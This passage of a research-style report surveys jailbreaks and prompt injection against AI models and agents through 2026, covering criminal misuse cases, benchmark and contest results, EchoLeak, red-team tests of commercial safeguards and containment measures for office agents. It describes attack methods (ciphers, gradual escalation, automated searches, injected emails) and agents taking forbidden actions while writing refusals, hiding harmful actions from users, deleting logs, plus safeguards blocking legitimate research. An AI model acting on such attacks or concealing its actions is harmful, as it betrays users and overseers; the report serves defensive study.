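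The same report describes an influence operation that Claude's safeguards only partly limited. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write propaganda for a local radio station and to score the station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political scoring, the operator gave it a neutral name and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator gave up on that and attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic removed the account after a tip from outside investigators.

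In other cases, criminals may not have needed a jailbreak. Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation that broke into more than 900 systems. Its operator used Claude to understand and repair the scanning software and to decide which stolen access was most valuable, and investigators documented no jailbreak. Most programmers who ask for help with a faulty scanner are not criminals, so a model may not refuse such a request.

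The sellers of EvilTokens, a phishing service, arranged their work around this difference. They built a jailbreak into the product, so customers got it automatically, as Storm-2139's buyers had. They used the jailbreak on open-weight models to write fraudulent emails, but used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to translate stolen ones. Check Point suggests they did so partly because translation looks innocent to a company watching for misuse.

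A report of AI-assisted crime does not by itself show that anyone jailbroke a model. Amazon said a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*. The attacker could have used jailbreaks, stolen accounts or a long series of requests that any model would answer.

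The difference affects how a company should respond. If an attacker overcame a refusal, as in Mexico, the company can block the technique or train the model to keep refusing for longer. If every request looked ordinary, the company has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic detected the Chinese group this way, after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

It is also hard to say how common such attacks are. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Most of these cases were probably much less dramatic than the published ones, which Anthropic describes as its most notable rather than typical. The total also leaves out everyone Anthropic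 did not catch and attackers who used other companies' models. Check Point notes that all the operations it covered came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not through the victims' defences.

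## Why a jailbroken model with tools is harder to contain

A jailbroken agent can act by itself, without needing a person to carry out what it writes. In the attack on Mexican government bodies, the AI ran about five commands for every prompt. With a chatbot that had no tools, the attacker would have had to copy and run each command, then report the result before getting the next one.

Ordinary businesses face a similar problem if an attacker gains control of one session of an office agent. A building firm's agent, for example, might be able to read mail, open files and send payments.

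### From forbidden text to unwanted actions

A jailbroken chatbot could write the attacker a convincing fake invoice, but someone at the firm would still have to pay it and might get suspicious. The office agent can pay it at once. This also makes output checks harder. If a classifier stops a dangerous answer halfway through, the part the attacker has already received may be useless. A payment can't be stopped halfway, so any check has to happen before the agent makes it.

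The agent's individual actions may look harmless. Opening an invoice, looking up a supplier, updating its bank details and sending a payment are all normal office work, but together they can amount to theft. Attackers can also split up a request to a chatbot, but they then have to put the pieces together themselves, whereas an agent does that for them.

When an agent uses a firm's credentials, the firm's bank sees a valid login. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, illustrates the problem with an imaginary procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and can then change contracts and approve payments.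 The attack takes longer to detect because the trusted agent carried out every action, so the logs look legitimate.

One person can also use agents against many victims, as in the extortion carried out with Claude Code. The Australian guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so a firm may learn of a problem only after the agent has finished.

A model with tools can take actions that are impossible to undo, whereas a firm can delete a chatbot's bad answer before anyone uses it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Nobody had jailbroken it and the harm was small, but a deleted backup or a leaked contract can be just as hard to reverse.

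### Tests with harmful requests

Jailbreaks would worry businesses less if they left agents unable to complete tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task had four versions, some with more detail or a hint, for a total of 440. To complete a task, an agent had to use between two and eight different tools, usually in a particular order. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real emails or payments.

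The harm score measured how much of each task the agent completed, mostly through fixed checks such as whether it had emailed the right person, so an agent that stopped refusing but did the task poorly would get a low score. The table shows the results for four models with and without a simple jailbreak that the researchers adapted from one for chatbots.

| Model | Harm score, no jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, no jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
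|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral's model hardly needed a jailbreak. The others became much more harmful with one and stayed competent. The jailbroken Claude scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o's score fell somewhat more, from 89.9% on the harmless versions to 84.2%. Jailbreaking therefore reduced performance only slightly, but the tasks were fairly easy, so these results are weak evidence about long, difficult operations. The models are also two years old.

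In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models in February 2026. They asked for data the models should not access, usually with a jailbreak, in six fields including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They counted any attempt to use a tool in a forbidden way as a failure. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no such attempt in 80% of trials, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt raised this rate to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

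Claude led mostly because it did not use the tools in 74% of trials under ordinary instructions. When the models did use a tool, all six followed the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. A business that buys an agent wants it to use its tools, so these rates are probably more relevant.

Sometimes a model refused in its final answer after it had already attempted the forbidden action. This happened 219 times (about 5% of trials) even with the safety reminder. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden action. In some of these cases, the model may have fetched the data and then decided not to share it, which is better than leaking it. But if the action were a payment, a refusal afterwards would come too late to prevent the harm. A monitor that read only the final answer would have recorded these cases as successful refusals.

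Gupta, Saha and colleagues found a similar gap in five open-weight models (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026). With tools, each model took an unsafe action on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. In four of the five, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Artificially strengthening this signal mostly made the models stop using tools instead of using them safely.

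This looks like mismatched generalisation, since refusal training has mainly taught models what to write. However, the versions with tools also named the tools to use, and that change in wording may explain part of the gap. Training for agents is also improving. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, though it also refused more harmless ones.

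### Instructions from memory, other agents and strangers

A jailbreak of a chatbot usually ends with the conversation, but some agents keep notes between sessions. A false note that a supplier has changed banks could mislead the office agent long after the attacker has gone, and the agent could pass the mistake on to other agents. The Australian guidance warns that an attacker who compromises one agent can affect another that fully trusts it.

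Agents also read material written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover GPT-5 Jailbreak and Zero-Click AI Agent Attacks* (2025) describes demonstrations in which a shared document, a support ticket and an email each made an AI assistant act against its user. In another, a calendar invitation let researchers control the lights, shutters and boiler of a home connected to Google's Gemini. The attackers in these cases did not need an account with the AI company, so banning accounts would not have stopped them.

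The best evidence on how often such attacks work comes from public contests. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes and with sponsorship and judges from the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

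Attacks by the agent's own user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was larger when the goal was a forbidden action, at 4.2% for user attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones. (These per-session rates are higher than the overall rate of 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, apparently because one session could include several attempts.) A business that vets its users but lets its agent read email from anyone is therefore still exposed to the kind of attack that succeeds more often.

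A later Gray Swan contest covered only attacks made through outside material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The user could have found this in the record of the agent's actions, but such records are often too long for people to check.

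Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 figures because they count single attempts and the task was harder. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as an upper bound, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker seldom has. But successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so even a 0.5% rate is a danger to an agent that reads hundreds of emails from strangers.

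The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest, up to August 2026, with goals such as destroying data and making unintended payments. Gray Swan has also started a bounty for attacks on agent software that companies use in real products, which should show how far the simulated results apply to those products. Newer models seem to resist attacks better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test.

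### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, with a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. An employee did not have to click on anything in the email. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, the email could cause confidential data to leave the company. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents among the data Copilot could reach by design.

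EchoLeak was a prompt injection, but it is relevant to jailbreaks because it shows how little power an assistant needs to do damage. Copilot could not send email by itself (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but the data still got out through other parts of Microsoft's software. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections and two other protections.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public record of the flaw, rates its technical impact as "total" but lists no exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anyone lost data.

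### What one session can reach

The damage an attacker can do through the building firm's agent depends mainly on the agent's permissions. Suppose the firm has £180,000 in the bank and keeps contracts and payroll records in its files.

| The agent's permissions | Money within reach | Information within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, files and payments | £180,000 | All mail and files |
| Mail and files | None directly | All mail and files |
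| Mail and payments | £180,000 | All mail, including attachments |
| Files and payments | £180,000 | All files |
| All three, with a limit of £500 per payment | £180,000, in 360 payments | All mail and files |
| All three, with a manager's approval for payments over £500 and a limit of £2,000 a day on the rest | £2,000 a day, unless the manager approves more | All mail and files |

With access to the firm's files, mail and payments, the agent can look up what the firm owes and make a false payment resemble a real one. Removing access to files or mail makes this harder, but the agent could still pay out the whole balance. Removing access to payments stops the agent from moving money itself, but it could still tell an employee that a supplier has new bank details, and the employee might then pay the wrong person.

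The limit of £500 per payment does little by itself. At one payment every ten seconds, the agent would empty the account in an hour. The daily limit helps much more, because it caps each day's loss however fast the agent makes payments. If nobody noticed for three days, the firm would lose £6,000.

The payment controls do not protect the payroll records. An attacker typing to the agent can read the records in its answers. One who has planted instructions in an email also needs a way to get the data out of the firm, and EchoLeak shows that the firm should not count on having blocked every such route.

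### Ordinary containment and its costs

Least privilege means limiting an agent's permissions to what its task requires. It works even if the model is completely fooled, so it is the best place to start. But it takes effort to maintain, because tasks change and staff find it easier to add permissions than to remove them. In the Australian guidance's procurement example, the company reviewed its agent's permissions only once, when it first installed the agent. Least privilege also cannot remove a dangerous permission that the task requires, such as the ability to make payments for an agent that pays invoices.

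The actions that remain dangerous can require human approval. The guidance recommends that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need it. Approval takes staff time, and a manager who sees 50 correct payments a day may stop checking them closely. The manager should also check the original invoice, since a compromised agent might describe it falsely. Ordinary users have even less chance of spotting a problem. After reviewing Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, Simon Willison wrote that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions, as VentureBeat reported in March 2026.

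Isolation separates the agent from systems and material it does not need. The building firm could use one agent to read outside mail and another to make payments, with strict rules about what the first can pass to the second. This would cost more to set up, and the payment agent might lack information it needs. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly gave its customers a similar choice after EchoLeak by adding options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Using these options makes Copilot safer, but it may miss something relevant.

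Logs of an agent's actions let the firm detect an attack and repair the damage. But agents produce a lot of repetitive data, and when several work together it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake. An agent may also delete the logs. In another of the guidance's hypothetical cases, an agent's job is to install software updates, but an employee asks it to clear the firewall's logs as well, and it does so because its permissions allow it. The guidance therefore recommends keeping logs where agents cannot change them.

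Finally, the firm can revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords or keys it uses to reach other systems. This stops further actions through those systems but does not recover money or data. It also stops the agent's legitimate work, so staff may hesitate if they are not sure an attack has happened. Credentials that expire when a task ends avoid some of this hesitation. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, which would have been much harder if the key had lasted only a day. But short-lived credentials would not have protected the building firm, because an agent can empty its account in an hour.

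The agencies behind the guidance do not seem to think these measures are enough yet. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive material. By that standard, the building firm should not let its agent make payments.

### Do tools also help the defender?

A defender could argue that tools make a jailbroken model easier to contain. Once a chatbot has given someone dangerous instructions, the company cannot see what they do with them. But an agent making a payment has to use a payment system, where ordinary software can check the amount and recipient, keep a record and block the payment. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt agents, all of which depend on the agent's actions being visible.

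Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence for this view. They ran part of their test with software that blocked forbidden actions and removed private data from the tools' output. Under ordinary instructions, this reduced the share of trials in which a model revealed private data by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 points (the Chinese model GLM-4.7). In one trial, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning. It still tried to read four passwords and keys because it expected the access controls to stop it if necessary, and they did.

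The same rules flagged 3.8% of trials with legitimate requests. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of DeepSeek's flagged actions were questionable, since it sometimes fetched far more data than the task required. Even so, a business with a busy agent would face many interruptions.

Blocking forbidden actions did not noticeably reduce how often the models attempted them, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. The block therefore has to work every time, and it can only enforce rules that someone has thought of. A payment system that rejects unknown recipients still cannot verify that a known supplier delivered the bricks. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, which are the hardest to describe in a rule. They still recommend defences around the model, because better training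 alone has not stopped the attacks.

The defender's argument is good when the business owns the tools, as the building firm does, but much weaker when a criminal runs the agent. The people behind the extortion and espionage campaigns chose their own tools and had no reason to add a spending limit or ask a manager for approval. The victims had only their usual network security. The AI company could still see the requests to its model and close the accounts, but it first had to recognise the attack among its other customers' requests.

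## Tests of commercial safeguards in 2026 and what jailbroken models could still do

By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. On 17 February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In a study published in May, Zhu and colleagues tried the technique on the biology classifier Anthropic was then using. They sent 25 forbidden requests to each of three protected Claude models, and the classifier failed to stop 92% to 100% of them.

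The January result measured security in hours of expert work, which is a good measure only while attacks require experts. A similar change happened in 2023, when a program took over the work of hobbyists who wrote jailbreaks by hand. An automated search probably triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so a company that monitors its accounts has a chance of catching it. But the classifier alone no longer offered much protection against a well-equipped attacker.

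The defenders' lead had also been limited to weapons, while several of the most important tests of 2026 were about hacking, where harmful and legitimate work look much more alike. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of a difficult set of dangerous biology examples but only 80.6% of a similar set for cybersecurity. The sets contain different examples, so the size of the gap means little, but a lower detection rate for cybersecurity is what one would expect.

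### Six hours for GPT-5.5

AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in spring 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. In AISI's 2025 comparison, jailbreaking the better-protected model on biology took just over seven hours. The subjects differ, but the GPT-5.5 result doesn't look like an improvement.

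OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The version it gave the institute to recheck had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Other outside testers also attacked the model, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak confirmed in their campaigns. This is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because they could block known attacks and still miss new ones.

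### GPT-5.6 and its repeated repairs

OpenAI put much more effort into securing GPT-5.6, whose system card appeared on 9 July. The safeguards on Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 chip-hours, equivalent to one specialised AI chip running for about 80 years.

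OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take an agent hundreds of steps. With all safeguards running, an attacker using the jailbreak could at first complete 10.0% of the tasks, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The test covered only this jailbreak, and other testers were finding more.

Four private firms attacked the system for over a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every one, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. After each round, AISI reported its jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks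 AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The institute's testers had help that a criminal would not get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the written reasoning of the AI system that decides what to block, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI gave them this access so that they could find weak points more systematically. An outsider would probably need longer than the reported "within hours". How much longer is unknown, but a criminal can spend months trying.

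OpenAI is less concerned about narrow jailbreaks, because serious hacking takes an agent dozens or hundreds of turns and an attacker might need a new jailbreak for each one. This reasoning does not apply to the jailbreaks AISI found, which kept working through long tasks.

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.6 seems to have come from the safeguards around the model. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the model alone, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. On requests for severely dangerous biology, 94.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of GPT-5.5's. But it wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless biology requests, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5.

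Successful jailbreaks were also becoming more useful to attackers. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Sol in seven. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Sol did not finish a second simulation with somewhat better defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

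### DeepSeek and the price of a jailbreak

The safeguards on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that its maker also sells as an online service, were far weaker. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, which used requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked plainly. The testers then tried three kinds of jailbreak, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject.

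Someone had written the quickest of the three for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. Without any changes, it worked on every request to V4-Pro.

Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, as Struppek and colleagues stress. But anyone with the skill and hardware to run such a model can also train it not to refuse, so a jailbreak matters most to people who lack that skill or hardware. They would use DeepSeek's own service, which FAR.AI tested. On that service, DeepSeek could have put a classifier in front of the model or simply blocked a jailbreak that was already public.

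Jailbreaking V4-Pro gives an attacker a somewhat outdated model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in April 2026 and put its general abilities about eight months behind the best available models. On cybersecurity, AISI found it similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier. That is roughly the level of the best models in late 2025, and the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 suggests that a skilled group can already do a lot with models that capable.

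In July FAR.AI calculated the cost of jailbreaking four other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that assembled attacks from known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions. The cost was what an attacker would spend to find a universal attack with the same program, meaning one that succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

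Finding an attack that worked in every subject cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The program found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, while AISI kept finding them within hours, because the two measured what different kinds of attacker could do. FAR.AI's $14,000 price is for one method, in which the attacker puts in little effort and lets the program do the work, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. A determined attacker would look for a cheaper method. FAR.AI also reports that expert skill multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. An expert who charged $200 an hour and took six hours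 would cost $1,200, although AISI's experts also had special access.

All four models faced the same attacks, so comparing them is more useful than looking at any single price. FAR.AI reports that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. If so, the weaker results come from a lack of investment rather than a technical obstacle. An attacker whom Sol refuses can use Grok instead, so the benefit of Sol's safeguards depends on how much less capable Grok is.

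### Cisco's long conversations

Most published tests send a model one prompt and judge one answer, but a real attacker can continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two kinds of attack. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 2,006 single prompts each. They also made 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows results for four of the models.

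| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as Claude in conversations. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts, which suggests that persistence does not always help attackers. The two tests used different prompts, which may partly explain these results.

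Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest failure rate, 88.30%, when its reasoning mode was switched off. With reasoning on, the same model failed 43.47% of the time. A business might turn reasoning off to get faster or cheaper answers without knowing that this also makes the model much less secure.

These percentages cover all kinds of unwanted output. On single prompts, the models' weakest areas included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that a model gives weapons instructions. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that come with a finished product. Cisco concludes that businesses need protection outside the model, and it sells such protection. The UK institute's experience with GPT-5.6 gives some independent support for this conclusion but also shows that such protection can fail.

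In July, The Next Web relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by escalating gradually (*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The chatbots gave them information about biological weapons. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

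The story's headline also says that success rates "hit 88%". That figure almost certainly comes from the May report, which covered the same number of models from the same five companies and had the same range of results. It covers all kinds of harmful request, so it is not the chance of getting help with a biological weapon. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, goes further and refers to "bioweapon recipes" in the headline. The Next Web's phrase, "information about biological weapons", could mean anything from a textbook fact to a laboratory procedure, and the danger depends on which it is.

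The Next Web also reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism read some of the conversations and judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of the users may have used jailbreaks, and others may just have asked.

By contrast, Claude's safeguards were too strict during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch mainly from rodents. They blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens. A company that tightened its safeguards in response to Cisco's findings would probably block more legitimate work like this.

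### Nude images from OpenAI's and Google's models

In October 2026, researchers got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures that the models' safeguards should have blocked. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica story, describes the method as fairly consistent but gives no success rate. Neither company had explained how it would respond. *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reports that newer models are said to be more vulnerable than older ones.

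That comparison is hard to interpret without figures. A newer model might have weaker safeguards, or it might just be better at understanding indirect requests, as GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at reading encoded ones. But the basic finding is plausible, since Storm-2139's customers were already getting forbidden images out of Microsoft's service in 2024.

Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture, so with images companies also lose the usual reassurance that an attacker needs many good answers. The picture does not have to be accurate either, so a slight loss of quality from the jailbreak would hardly protect the victim.

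### Does a jailbreak make the model worse at the task?

For text, the quality of the answer matters a great deal. If the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured on mathematics in 2025 were typical, someone planning a poisoning would get mostly wrong instructions.

Zhu and colleagues tested this hope with 28 jailbreaks. A few came from academic papers, but most came from experienced red-teamers, including some who had submitted them to Anthropic for a reward and some who worked for the British and American governments' testing bodies. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best-performing one for each jailbreak and question set, as a sensible attacker would. The table compares their results with those of the 2025 study and OpenAI's test.

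| Study | Model and task | Jailbreaks | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Models trained to refuse mathematics | Worst case | Up to 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, science questions | Average of the 28 | 33.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, science questions | Average of the 28 | 7.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, science questions | Automated search | 2% |
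| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals, an agent task | Average of a few | 40% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity tasks | Best from automated search | 0.7% |

The 2025 and 2026 results differ partly because 92% is a worst case and most of the later figures are averages. The rest of the difference probably has several causes.

Stronger models are better at handling disguised requests. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the request into some kind of cipher, which the model had to decode before it could answer. Haiku 4.5 often failed to do this, while Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. In a sample of answers from three models, correct decoding was closely linked to correct answers. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance very little in every model stronger than Haiku.

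The jailbreaks were also better. Earlier research had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers, whose inventors often only had to show that the model stopped refusing. Anthropic's reward programmes paid for detailed answers to forbidden questions, so they in effect selected jailbreaks that kept the model competent.

The loss also varied with the task. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mostly tested memory. Mathematics takes several steps, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too, so the loss measured in the 2025 study may be unusually large. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as only suggestive because they had just five sets of questions.

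The 40% loss on an agent task is weak evidence that jailbreaking makes models worse at hacking, which is also agent work. The figure is an average from a preliminary experiment with some of the jailbreaks, and attackers can choose a jailbreak that reduces performance less. When OpenAI turned blocking off, Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the best jailbreak OpenAI had found and 83.6% without it. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared to leave its hacking skills intact, and Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

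The automated search got past Anthropic's classifier more often than any other jailbreak, and the versions that evaded it best did no more damage to the model's answers than the rest. Defenders had also hoped that the disguises needed to get past a good classifier would do the most damage, and some results fit this. Certain complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests past the classifier, but the model lost about a third of its performance. Cunningham and colleagues had feared in January that some attack would break this pattern, as the automated search did.

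These results do not prove that a jailbroken model could guide a novice through making a weapon, because multiple-choice questions do not test whether someone can repair a failed experiment from written advice. But a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, released some months earlier, on all five sets of questions. Any remaining loss of quality from jailbreaking therefore gives a company a few months of protection at most, until the next model makes up for it.

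### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows why it would be a mistake to rank all the percentages from 2026 in one list. In that study, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways.

One of the eight kinds of jailbreak translated the requests into less common languages. A crude judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, the highest rate of the eight. An AI judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four (2.7%), the lowest rate. When the researchers read one model's 50 answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so the crude judge was plainly wrong about those. The AI judge may still have been wrong about other answers,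 and the study had no human verdicts on individual answers to check it against.

The number of attempts can turn a ranking upside down too. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a method based on fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. The rewriting method had been allowed up to 25 answers per request and the fictional one a single answer. When both were allowed up to five, the fictional method won by 50 points. (The researchers also changed how the rewriting method searched, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.)

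Tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced very different results. The cloud company Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while FAR.AI broke its safeguards almost every time. Ubicloud used two published attack methods from a standard public test, and FAR.AI used three others. Both results can be correct, because a model that resists two well-known methods may still be vulnerable to others. The results also differed for harmful requests made without a jailbreak. The model refused all of FAR.AI's requests but scored 84.42 on Ubicloud's broader set.

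| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism that DeepSeek's service answered when jailbroken | 98% to 100% |
| Conley and Chang | Attacks of all kinds that worked in conversations with 15 models, without product filters | 7.89% to 88.30% |
| OpenAI | Hacking tasks completed with one jailbreak while all safeguards were running | 10.0%, then 0% |
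| Zhu and colleagues | Forbidden biology requests that Anthropic's classifier failed to block, using automated search | 92% to 100% |

Ranking these results would be misleading because the attacks took very different amounts of effort. Anthropic's biology classifier would appear about as weak as DeepSeek's safeguards, even though specialists had to build an automated search to get past the classifier and someone using an old social media post needed only 15 minutes to get past DeepSeek's safeguards. Comparisons within one study, such as Cisco's of 15 models or FAR.AI's of four, are much more reliable, provided every model faced the same attacks and the same judge.

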